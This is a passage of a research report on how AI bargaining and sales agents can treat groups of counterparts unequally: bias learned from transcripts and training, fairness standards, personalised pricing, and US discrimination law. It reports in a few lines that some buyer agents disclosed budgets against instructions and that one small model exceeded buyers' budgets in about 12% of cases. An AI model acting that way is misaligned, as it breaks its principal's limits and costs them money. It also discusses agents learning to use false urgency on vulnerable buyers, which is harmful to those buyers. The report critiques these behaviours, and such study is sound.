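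Always choosing the most likely reply can also hide a gap. If sellers had refused group B 45% of the time and group A 25%, a counteroffer would be the most likely reply to both, and the agent would never refuse anyone. The gap in the agent's behaviour can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in the transcripts.

### Practice against simulated buyers

Reinforcement learning can create unequal treatment even if the sellers in the corpus treated everyone alike. If the simulated partner was trained on human transcripts, the agent can learn from that partner which kinds of people concede.

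Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* how much an agent's behavior depends on the partner it trains with. Most dialogues in DealOrNoDeal end in agreement, so a partner that imitates them tends to accept even bad deals. In one dialogue printed in the paper, the partner accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and scored 0 out of 10, while the agent scored 8. An agent rewarded only for its own points learned to concede nothing when trained with such partners.

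The researchers then had people bargain with several versions of the agent, about 100 people for each. Almost 20% of the negotiations with the selfish agent ended without a deal, compared with about 5% for a fair agent, which had practised on the same partner but lost reward whenever its score and its partner's were unequal. People averaged 4.7 points against the selfish agent and 5.7 against the fair one, although the agents' own scores did not differ significantly.

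The same process could produce a gap between groups of people, though Chawla and colleagues did not compare groups. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent can settle at $130, which is $30 above the seller's minimum, or hold out for $145, which brings $45 above the minimum if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise. Holding out earns more on average if more than two-thirds of buyers accept. If simulated buyers accept 75% of the time when their messages contain a certain cue and 60% of the time when they don't, holding out earns an average of $33.75 from the first group and $27 from the second. The agent therefore earns the most by holding out for $145 when the cue appears and settling at $130 when it doesn't.

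If the agent treated buyers with a particular cue differently because simulated buyers with that cue accept offers more often, this would be statistical discrimination, learned from the buyers' side of the transcripts. The difference in acceptance rates may be an error in the simulation, in which case real buyers with the cue would walk away more often than the simulation predicts.

An agent can learn this unequal treatment only if the simulated buyers give cues about who they are, and in many training environments they have no personal details at all. In the environment that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, each side knows the item, the item's past prices, its own price limit, and the messages and offers so far.

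In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models, sellers took more from some buyers than from others. OpenAI's o3 got the best results as a seller. On average, it opened at three times its minimum price, then conceded quickly to close the deal. It captured 67.7% of the surplus when the buyer was another copy of o3, but 88.4% when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded faster than any other buyer. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, meaning that the seller uses successive offers to find out how much each buyer will pay.

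An agent that bargains this way with people would charge more on average to any group whose members tend to concede quickly, even if it had no information about who belongs to that group. How the difference arises does not settle whether it is unfair.

### Rewarding what came before a sale

A firm can use its sales records to choose which staff messages an agent should copy. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how the Israeli company AISO Boost did this for Javo, a sales agent for websites. Tannenbaum is the company's founder and chief executive, and the study had no independent statistical review.

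The company started with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and 4.6 million commercial conversations. It first trained the model to imitate the sellers' messages. It then used preference training on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the message marked as better came before progress towards a sale, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left.

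This method favours replies that work on the majority of customers. Suppose a brisk reply leads to a sale with 60% of customers from group A and 30% from group B, while a patient reply works with 40% of A and 60% of B. If 80% of customers are from A, the brisk reply succeeds 54% of the time overall and the patient one 44%. A model that can't tell the groups apart will learn to be brisk with everyone, including those in group B, who respond better to patience.

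A model that can tell groups of customers apart may learn to treat each group differently. This might improve service if the model learns to be patient with customers who want more explanation. But it might also learn that false urgency works on customers who sound old or inexperienced, because the training rewards any message that precedes a sale.

The method can also give a message credit for the customer's circumstances. If sellers were friendlier to group A and group A bought more because its members had more money, friendly messages to A will appear in the preferred half of the pairs more often than their effect justifies. Comparing messages from similar points in the conversation reduces this problem but cannot account for facts that never come up in the conversation.

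Some features of Javo limit the damage. Additional training examples taught it not to offer discounts outside the website's policy, and a filter checked its prices, so it had little room to charge people different amounts. Tannenbaum also says it did not ask for or infer customers' age, health or financial hardship. The company removed identifying details from the training conversations, but as the greeting example shows, a model can still learn from what remains.

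In a trial on 100 websites, Javo turned 21.6% more of the visitors who used the chat into customers or qualified leads than an agent running on GPT-5.2 did. The trial had 14.8 million visitors, including those who saw no agent or a human agent. The planned subgroup analyses covered industry, device, price level, conversation language, source of the visit and whether the visitor was new. None covered demographic characteristics such as sex, age or ethnicity, although language may be a rough proxy for national origin. The results therefore do not show whether Javo served some demographic groups worse than others.

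Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, also selected human messages by their results. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players make and break alliances in private talks. The researchers kept 18,420 messages from periods after which the sender gained territory, and fine-tuned three language models to imitate them.

To measure the effect, the researchers had another model check messages for eight tactics, including reasoning, compliments and apologies. After fine-tuning, the three models used a mix of tactics closer to that of human players. They came closest in building rapport, giving compliments and apologising. The study suggests that models readily pick up a social manner from transcripts, which matters because sellers can discriminate through warmth as well as price.

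Li and colleagues did not systematically screen the messages for social biases or hate speech, and they warn that their models "may inherit and propagate problematic patterns" from those messages. Selecting messages from successful players does not replace this screening, because an insulting or biased message can also come before a gain. Li and colleagues also did not test whether the fine-tuned models treated groups differently or won more games.

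### Biases from earlier training

A general language model learns from text in which some names and dialects appear more often alongside poverty, crime or particular jobs before it is fine-tuned on negotiation transcripts. Those associations may affect how it bargains even if every seller in the transcripts treated all buyers alike. If sellers did discriminate, fine-tuning may strengthen the associations.

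Researchers first found inherited biases of this kind in chatbots designed for conversation rather than negotiation. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) trained two models on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One wrote its replies word by word, and the other selected them from 500,000 real messages. They gave each model 300,000 pairs of messages that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". In a second test, they replaced standard English words with words they associated with African American English, such as "dis" for "this". An automatic classifier judged which replies were offensive.

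| Offensive replies | Male words | Female words | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Model that retrieved replies | 21.1% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 16.4% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The model that wrote its own replies also replied negatively more often to messages with female words (1.15% against 0.71%), and its replies to those messages contained more words about family.

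The retrieval model gives the clearer evidence that bias came from the transcripts, because it started with random word representations and learned only from Twitter. The other model started with representations trained on different text, which may have added other biases. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure the gap in the Twitter conversations, so it is unclear whether the models reduced or widened it.

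The gender test is also limited as evidence about negotiation, because it measures how the models respond when people mention women, which may differ from how they respond to women. A message such as "she has a really cute laugh" may have been written by a man.

Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, studied a situation closer to that of a negotiating agent, which often learns the counterpart's name at the start. They had two copies of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, talk to each other, and made the first speaker begin with "Hi! My name is" followed by a name typical of a gender or ethnic group in the United States.

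In roughly a million of these conversations, words such as "mall", "fashion" and "waitress" appeared disproportionately often after women's names, and "finance", "poker" and "salesman" after men's. The second speaker's first reply also varied with the ethnic group associated with the name. Of the replies containing "real name", 96% followed names associated with Black people. After one speaker introduced itself as Latonya, the other asked if the name was Latoya and said it had never heard of anyone with that name.

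Smith and Williams measured the overall effect with a classifier that guessed the gender of the first speaker's name from the rest of the conversation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 51.5% of the time for names that almost always belong to one gender, and 50.15% for names that men and women share more often. The average effect was therefore small, although some individual replies were offensive. Larger models tended to show more gender bias than smaller ones, but the largest had only 2.7 billion parameters.

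BlenderBot was trained first on Reddit discussions and then on smaller collections of conversations that taught it skills such as empathy. Researchers cannot tell from conversations between copies of BlenderBot which stage produced the biases. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of their size in current models.

### Knowing what a counterpart wants

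An agent may recognise something about a counterpart without using it to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale. The deal had ten terms, including price, colour, delivery date and warranty, and each side had its own random priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

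In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one than when neither side had the list. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Telling the models to plan what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

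This suggests that a model able to guess a person's limits from a name will not necessarily exploit them, but the evidence applies mainly to general models not trained to bargain. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for turning information into profit, and the seller trained this way in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* learned to find the customer who would pay most. An imitation model can charge some buyers more without any strategy, by copying the higher prices human sellers charged them without working out the reason.

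An accommodating seller can also treat buyers unequally. If an agent gives buyers what it predicts they want, those whose wishes it predicts most accurately will get the best deals. An agent that misinterprets some dialects would then serve their speakers worse, even without a goal of exploiting them.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on the two sides' priorities. An agent that opens with a higher price for some groups could therefore charge them more, even if it bargains with everyone the same way afterwards.

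### Tracing a gap to the transcripts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a negotiation corpus and finds that the agent charges women $7 more than men for the same bicycle. The cause could be unequal treatment in the transcripts, a bias in the original model, or something else about the fine-tuning. The remedy depends on the cause, because cleaning the corpus will not help much if the original model already charged women more.

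Measuring the original model's gap under the same instructions is a natural first step, but the comparison can mislead. A chat model that concedes too readily may give every buyer the lowest possible price, leaving no gap to measure. Fine-tuning it on any bargaining transcripts, even perfectly fair ones, may make it hold out for more and reveal a bias it already had.

To separate these causes, the developer needs a third model, trained in the same way on an altered corpus in which the sellers treat both groups alike. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

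| Model | Extra price for women |
|---|---|
| Original model, with instructions only | $2 |
| Fine-tuned on the altered corpus | $3 |
| Fine-tuned on the original corpus | $7 |

Here, $2 of the $7 gap was already present in the original model, and learning to bargain added $1. The unequal treatment in the transcripts added the other $4, which is the difference between the two fine-tuned models. Someone who compared only the original model with the finished agent would wrongly attribute $5 to that unequal treatment.

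It is difficult to alter the corpus without changing anything else. The developer could shuffle the names among the conversations, so that each price occurs equally often with men's and women's names. But this leaves every other clue to gender in place, and in the greeting example a third of the gap would remain. Changing the sellers' offers so that both groups get the same concessions removes the link between price and every clue. But the buyers' later messages were replies to the original offers, so they may no longer fit and need rewriting.

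The two corpora should also be the same size and have the same average price, or the agents may differ for reasons unrelated to the groups. Since two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, the developer should train several on each corpus. The developer can also create corpora with gaps of, say, $0, $8 and $16. If the transcripts are the cause, the agent's gap should grow with the gap in the corpus.

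Recent studies of trained negotiators have used parts of this design. Tannenbaum compared the original model with Javo on a sales benchmark, where the score rose from 5.73 out of 10 to 6.51 after imitation and 7.01 after the full training. The comparison measured only how well each version sold, though it could also have covered how each treated different groups of customers.

Bergemann and colleagues show why testing after every training stage is useful. They first trained models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, their smaller model captured 22.4% of the surplus before training, 40.8% after imitation and 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning undid the gain because its reward gave nothing for walking away, even from a deal that would have lost money, and so encouraged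 the model to close deals on poor terms. Comparing only the first and last versions would suggest that training had hardly any effect. A disparity between groups could disappear and return in the same way.

In *AgreeMate*, Chatterjee and colleagues examined which words influenced how their models processed other words. One component focused on verbs such as "sell" in both the original and fine-tuned models, which suggests that this focus came from the original training. Another responded more strongly in the fine-tuned buyer than in the fine-tuned seller. Similar methods might help locate the source of a bias, but this analysis used a single sample conversation and did not examine cues to group membership.

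The project's bias score, when averaged across buyers, can hide unequal treatment. The score is −1 if the price matches the seller's target and +1 if it matches the buyer's. Suppose those targets are $180 and $90, and an agent sells to men at $125 and to women at $145. The scores are about +0.22 for men and −0.22 for women. If there are as many women as men, the average is zero, which indicates no bias even though women pay $20 more.

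Neither these projects nor the Diplomacy study retrained a model on an altered corpus to see whether a gap between groups would shrink. The closest experiment is by Liu and colleagues, who retrained their reply-writing model after adding a copy of each relevant Twitter exchange with the gender words swapped, and did the same for the words they associated with race. The gap in offensive replies to messages with male and female words fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5. The one-point gap between standard and African American English almost vanished.

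Most of the other gaps shrank, which supports the view that the models had learned them from the transcripts, but the gap in positive replies between male and female words grew from 0.09 points to 0.19. The added copies also made the corpus about 60% larger, and the new model used far fewer family words with everyone, so the change affected more than the balance between groups. A negotiation experiment could avoid this by replacing conversations instead of adding them, and it could measure prices as well as the wording of replies.

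## Deciding which differences between counterparts are unfair

Two people who haggle over the same bicycle will often pay different prices, and the difference may be fair. One may have opened lower, wanted the bicycle less or been more willing to walk away. An auditor, meaning anyone who judges whether a negotiating agent treats people fairly, needs a standard for telling fair differences from unfair ones. Several standards exist, and an agent can rarely meet them all.

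### Five standards

An agent treats counterparts the same if its behaviour doesn't change when only the group cue changes. If Emily gets the bicycle for $140, Daniel should get it for $140 after writing the same messages. A buyer who did exactly what another buyer did and still paid more can object without a theory of how to divide a surplus. But an agent can meet this standard and still charge one group more. For example, if women open with higher offers than men, a seller who splits the difference with everyone will charge women more on average.

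Requiring the same average price for each group would catch that difference. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, measure price fairness as the gap between the prices a seller charges two groups. Price affects buyers directly, and an auditor can compare prices without knowing anyone's private limit. The comparison also picks up the effect of proxies for group membership. However, it leaves out everyone who walked away without a deal.

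A third standard is that buyers should keep the same share of the surplus, such as the one-third that the buyer kept in the original $140 sale. The argument for it is that people bargain to gain something, and two buyers who pay the same price can gain very different amounts. Cohen and colleagues use a variant that compares the average gain in dollars, counting zero for anyone who doesn't buy. One problem with both versions is that people with higher limits would pay more, and some have high limits because they need the item badly or have nowhere else to go.

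The standard of an equal chance of a deal requires that the same proportion of each group end up buying. Cohen and colleagues give tuition and health care as examples, since exclusion from these can do more harm than a high price. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) adopts the standard for similar reasons and adds consumer credit to the examples. Even when the standard is met, one group can pay far more than another.

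The last standard concerns how the agent speaks to counterparts and explains itself to them. A buyer whose name the agent questions, as BlenderBot did with Latonya, has a complaint even if she pays the same price as everyone else. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) takes two ideas from organisational psychology: interpersonal fairness, which means a respectful tone, and informational fairness, which means a clear and honest explanation. An agent can meet this standard without revealing its principal's limit, as long as it is equally polite and forthcoming with everyone.

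To try out these ideas, Binkyte had one copy of GPT-4 propose a division of ten tokens and another accept or reject it. The proposals varied in tone, explanation and split, and the task was either collaborative or competitive, which made 24 combinations with five runs each. In the collaborative setting, the second model accepted most equal splits but rejected some for their condescending tone. It accepted 6–4 splits only when the proposal was both respectful and well explained, and it almost always rejected 7–3. However, Binkyte had instructed it to assess tone and explanation, which may have produced much of the effect. The experiment shows that an auditor can score tone and explanation separately from the outcome. It did not compare groups, and the evidence that people care about respect comes from older research on workplaces.

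### How the standards conflict

Suppose two buyers want the bicycle. One would pay up to $160 and the other up to $130, and the seller would accept $100. If both pay $115, the first keeps $45 of a $60 surplus (75%) and the second keeps $15 of a $30 surplus (50%). Splitting each surplus evenly would mean charging them $130 and $115. If both pay the same price p, their shares are (160 − p)/60 and (130 − p)/30, which are equal only when p is $100, and the seller then gains nothing.

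If the first buyer's limit is typical of men and the second's of women, no rule that leaves the seller a profit can give both groups the same price and the same share. For both groups to gain the same number of dollars, their prices would have to be $30 apart, such as $140 and $110.

The agent doesn't know the buyers' limits, so it has to estimate them to give everyone an equal share. Group membership may improve these estimates, so an agent that pursues equal shares can end up treating people differently because of their group.

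Deciding which differences are unfair gets harder when the chance of a deal is also considered. Suppose two groups are equal in size, with group A's limits spread evenly from $100 to $180 and group B's from $100 to $120. Suppose also that the seller names a price without haggling. The table shows the results of four ways of setting prices.

| Pricing rule | Price for A | Price for B | A who buy | B who buy | A's average gain | B's average gain |
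|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price for each group | $140 | $110 | 50% | 50% | $10 | $2.50 |
| Most profitable single price | $140 | $140 | 50% | 0% | $10 | $0 |
| Equal gain, by charging B less | $140 | $100 | 50% | 100% | $10 | $10 |
| Equal gain, by charging A more | $160 | $110 | 25% | 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |

A seller who has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit by ignoring group B. Buyers from A are then no better off than before, buyers from B get nothing, and the seller's profit falls. Charging each group its own price gives both the same chance of a deal, but their prices and gains are unequal.

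Cohen and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their fourth measure is the average limit of the people who didn't buy, because they reason that a group loses more when its non-buyers were willing to pay more. If two groups have different average limits, no pair of prices can make them equal on price, chance of buying, gain and this fourth measure at once. When limits are spread evenly upward from zero, the only two measures that can be equal at the same time are price and the average limit of non-buyers. In that case, moving prices a little closer together raises the combined gains of seller and buyers, but moving them too close can make the seller abandon the poorer group, as in the table. Cohen and colleagues advise choosing a single standard to suit the context.

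Another approach is to do the most for the worst-off group instead of aiming for equality. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) contrasts this Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, with parity between groups. Both groups gain equally in each of the last two rows of the table, but the last row achieves this by making A poorer. A Rawlsian would choose the row in which both groups gain $10, and would prefer separate prices to a single price that shuts B out.

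For an ordinary sale, the most defensible minimum standard is to treat buyers the same, because this depends on what the agent does, not on how buyers came to have their limits. Under this standard, a gap in average prices needs an explanation but does not by itself prove unfairness. For a loan or a home, the chance of reaching a deal should count for more.

### Guessing from the group average

Same treatment rules out statistical discrimination, which some people think is too strict. Any seller who guesses a buyer's limit has to generalise. Buyers who open at $110 usually go higher than buyers who open at $90, but a seller who relies on this will be wrong about some of them. These critics ask why a seller should ignore group membership if it also predicts what people will pay.

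Deciding whether a difference is unfair usually starts with the kind of group involved. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, argues that treating people differently is not wrong in itself, but often is when it is based on socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if it shapes how people deal with each other in many parts of life, as groups based on race, sex and religion do. A buyer can change her opening offer, but sellers at other shops will make the same guess about her sex.

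Some critics say that statistical discrimination fails to treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this means failing to respect their individuality, an idea he develops from philosophical work on autonomy. Taken literally, the criticism would rule out all generalising. On Eidelson's view, an agent that keeps a guess based on a woman's name after she has explained what she can afford seems worse than one that makes a first guess and then revises it based on what she says.

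Accurate predictions about a group can still harm members who differ from the average. Suppose an agent has learned, as in the earlier example, to hold out for $145 with buyers who give a certain cue and to settle at $130 with everyone else. Even if it correctly predicts that three in four buyers with the cue will accept $145, the fourth doesn't get a bicycle that buyers without the cue can have for $130.

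The reasons for a difference in limits matter too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one group may find it harder to search, bargain less hard, know less about competitors' prices or have had less financial education. They note that many of these reasons could be connected to systemic racism and sexism. A seller who charges such a group more profits from its disadvantage, even if the seller didn't cause it.

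Discrimination can also make the estimates behind it accurate. A buyer's reservation price depends partly on her other offers, so if most sellers quote women higher prices, a woman has reason to accept a higher price from the next seller. An agent that estimates a higher reservation price for women is then correct because other sellers have made the same estimate.

A bargaining agent can also usually learn more about a counterpart by asking a question in the chat, which takes almost no effort. Statistical discrimination is easier to excuse when better information is hard to get. The repair shops that Busse and colleagues studied quoted women higher prices than men, but not when callers named a price.

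### Charging each buyer what they will pay

A seller can also use many details about a buyer, whether or not they include the buyer's group, to estimate the most that buyer will pay. Economists call setting prices this way personalised pricing. Its defenders argue that it lets a seller serve people who could not afford a uniform price.

The best-known numbers come from the job-advertising site ZipRecruiter. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, showed new customers random monthly prices to find out who was sensitive to price, then used customers' registration answers to estimate the most profitable price for each. They predicted that personalised prices, compared with the best uniform price of $327, would raise profit by 19% and lower consumer surplus (the customers' total gain) by 25%, although 63% of customers would pay less. The 2021 working paper put the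 loss in consumer surplus at 23%, a figure that other authors still quote.

Whether personalised pricing is good for customers depends on how much weight the losers get. Most customers saved money, but the minority with high limits lost more in total than the majority saved. Personalised pricing scored higher when Dubé and Misra used measures of welfare that give more weight to customers who gain least. The customers who paid less tended to be smaller firms.

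The comparison also depends on which uniform price is used as the baseline. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and after the first experiment it chose $249, not $327. It also capped personalised prices at $499. With the cap, customers lost only 2% compared with a uniform price of $327, and profit still rose by more than 8%. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter charged, customers lost 11%.

These customers were businesses buying a service. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, cites the finding as evidence that more than 60% of "individual consumers" pay less, then gives the example of a single mother ordering groceries. The experiment does not show that she would benefit. Small firms may be more sensitive to price than large ones, but a poor household with one shop nearby may have little choice about what it pays.

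Some philosophers object to personalised pricing even if most people save. Moriarty (2021) argues in *Why Online Personalized Pricing is Unfair* that a retailer that personalises prices competes unfairly for the surplus, and should either disclose the practice or stop. *Big Data and Personalized Pricing* (2020) argues that the practice unfairly undermines consumers' ability to benefit from the market, which is the purpose of having a market. Another objection concerns envy. Dubé and Misra observe that unless everyone pays the same price, some customer will prefer someone else's deal.

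Moriarty's complaint applies only partly to haggling, because both sides know that the price can vary. But buyers who expect the seller to respond to their offers may not expect it to have studied their purchase history or postcode. An agent that uses a profile built from such data has an advantage the buyer doesn't know about, and the disclosure Moriarty asks for would cover the profile as well as the price.

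### Weak bargaining and urgent need

An agent can charge some buyers more, even without a profile of them, because they concede quickly or say they are desperate. Suppose a buyer writes that her bicycle was stolen and she starts a new job tomorrow. The seller's agent infers that she will pay $160 and refuses to go lower.

One view is that this is ordinary bargaining. She prefers the bicycle at $160 to no bicycle, nobody has deceived her, and sellers have no general duty to protect buyers from their own tactics. If negotiators could never profit from skill or patience, there would be little left to negotiate. The opposing view is that the seller did nothing to earn the extra money, since the bicycle is the same and is worth more to her today only because of her trouble.

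The case against the seller becomes much stronger if the agent invents the urgency, for instance by claiming that another buyer is on the way. It is also stronger if the buyer doesn't understand what she is giving up. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models buy and sell 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, although their instructions were to avoid this unless necessary. The sellers then made offers based on those budgets, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

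People who delegate their shopping face a related problem. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that consumers have to describe themselves for the agent to be useful, but sellers most want to know the maximum a consumer will pay. An agent that passes on the description may also reveal that maximum.

An agent that exploits a buyer's urgency or lack of negotiating skill is not necessarily discriminating, because neither trait defines a social group. But this still costs a group more if its members concede faster or are more often in a hurry. A cautious designer could let the agent respond to offers but bar it from raising a price, or refusing to lower one, because of what a buyer says about illness, debt or an emergency.

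### Does a loyal agent owe the counterpart fairness?

The seller's agent works for the seller, and any money it concedes for the sake of fairness is the seller's, so it might seem that only the buyer's agent should protect the buyer's interests.

Loyalty to a seller does not justify discrimination by an agent, because a seller who may not charge women more cannot authorize an agent, human or software, to do so. The agent therefore owes every counterpart the same treatment, and it can usually offer equal respect at no cost to its principal. It does not owe them an even division of the surplus. A human seller has no general duty to leave the buyer half, and an agent that did so without instructions would be giving away the money of a principal who trusted it. This changes if the agent serves both sides, as a marketplace's own agent might, or works for a public body with a duty to everyone it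 deals with.

Treating customers fairly can also benefit the seller. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment on customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the most valuable customers. In Xie's model, a price above what the buying agent considers reasonable damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, as long as the buyer can tell who made the offer.

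Even two agents that follow the same fairness rule may fail to agree. In Xie's model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on a share σ. Each applies its rule to its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer, m_S for the seller's agent and m_B for the buyer's. They can trade only if

(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

Suppose both shares are 25%, the seller's agent thinks the bicycle is worth $180 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent thinks it is worth $160. The seller's agent asks for $135 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $120, so there is no deal, although the seller would have accepted $100. Evidence about why the seller's agent arrived at $180 might help, as might a benchmark that both sides accept. Proof that the agent followed its rule would not, because it did follow the rule and there was still no deal.

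Xie does not discuss demographic groups, but the same condition affects them. If the seller's agent overestimates what the bicycle is worth to members of one group, those members will lose more deals than others even though the rule is worded identically for everyone, so an auditor could not find the problem by reading the rule alone.

### Small biases on a large scale

A prejudiced dealer might overcharge a few dozen people a year, while an agent that charges women $7 more for a bicycle costs them $7 million over a million sales to women. Each woman still loses only $7, so it is reasonable to ask whether the agent's bias is any worse for her than the dealer's.

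A $7 difference in price can be unfair if the same buyer keeps facing it. A buyer who dislikes one dealer's price can try another, and dealers differ in their prejudices. If most sellers use the same model, shopping around works less well because the next seller is likely to make the same mistake. An extra $7 on each of 40 purchases a year comes to $280.

The harm a practice does depends on more than the number of victims. Cohen and colleagues quote Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as being more concerned when a practice severely harms a small, vulnerable group. One dealer who adds thousands to a few loans may therefore deserve more urgent attention than a program that adds pennies to millions of purchases. A shared model has one advantage over many dealers, because a developer who finds its bias can correct it everywhere at once. A small gap is more important to look for at scale, but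 the same act is no more wrongful when a program performs it.

### When one side has a better agent

People can also get worse terms because of the model that represents them. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a marketplace for its staff four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

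Participants were assigned models at random, so their sex or ethnicity cannot explain the gap. They also could not see the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Asking the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with the weaker model could not compensate with tougher instructions.

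Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps in simulated sales. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average than a strong seller, and GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more. Weak models were also more likely to break their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. They warn that such losses would add up if consumers relied on small models on their phones while merchants ran large ones in the cloud. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

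A more capable agent may still benefit both sides. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 study of more than 5,000 games between over 30 models, covered dividing items, bargaining over treaties and agreeing on a shared budget. As models became more capable, the two sides gained more in total, but the stronger side also took more from the weaker. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Treaty bargaining was the most robust to unequal agents.

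A model's size and price only imperfectly predict which side will get the better deal. In a tournament of shipping negotiations, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that larger language models earned more on average when they represented the shipper. But one large model did extremely well and another of the same size did very badly, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of size itself. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the choice of AI provider can affect the division of surplus as much as the choice between a provider's stronger and weaker models.

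Paying for more computation sometimes helps. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), models competed against simple programs for customers in sealed-bid auctions. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with reasoning off and $1,936 with reasoning set to high. But in the games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, extra reasoning did not reliably bring better deals. The results may differ partly because auctions involve no haggling.

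On standard accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discrimination is based on real or perceived membership of a socially salient group. Users of a cheap model are not such a group, so losing $27 on a bicycle because Haiku negotiated for them is not discrimination on that basis alone. The other side's advantage is like that of having a better lawyer, which may be unfair without being discriminatory.

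The answer changes if some social groups tend to have weaker agents than others. If one ethnic group is poorer and more often relies on free models, a seller's agent that presses every weak opponent equally hard will leave that group worse off, which is disparate impact. A firm that gave customers from that group a weaker agent because of their ethnicity would be committing disparate treatment. An auditor who finds a price gap between groups should therefore also check which models represented them, because the seller's agent may have responded to the opposing model's weakness rather than to any cue about the person it represents.

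## What anti-discrimination and pricing law requires

A firm is generally legally responsible for the prices its bargaining agent agrees to, just as it is for prices a human salesperson agrees to. Whether a price gap between groups is unlawful depends on what the firm sells, where it sells it, which group pays more and what the buyer can prove.

### Intent, comparators and statistics

In the United States, a claim of disparate treatment requires proof of intent, but not of hostility. A seller who quotes Black buyers higher prices because he expects them to pay more intends to treat them differently, even if they do pay more on average. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use women's longer average lifespan as a reason to make them pay more than men into a pension fund.

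Few sellers admit to a discriminatory policy, so courts accept indirect evidence. Under *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the claimant usually points to a comparator, meaning a similar person outside her group whom the defendant treated better. The defendant must then give a legitimate reason, and the claimant can try to show that this reason is a pretext. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that a gross statistical disparity can be enough for prima facie proof of a pattern of discrimination.

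A disparate-impact claim does not require intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required high-school diplomas and test scores that had no proven link to job performance and excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Court ruled against the employer without finding that it meant to discriminate. A claimant must identify the practice and show that it causes the disparity. The defendant can answer that the practice is necessary, but the claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose.

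Claimants need some of this evidence before they can demand the firm's records. Since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal courts have dismissed complaints unless the alleged facts make the claim plausible. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) lists three sources of such facts: direct evidence such as a biased email, a comparison with another customer, and statistics gathered by journalists, regulators or earlier claimants. A buyer who negotiated with a program will rarely have any of these, because the program leaves no memos explaining its offers and she seldom knows what the previous buyer paid.

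### Federal law in the United States

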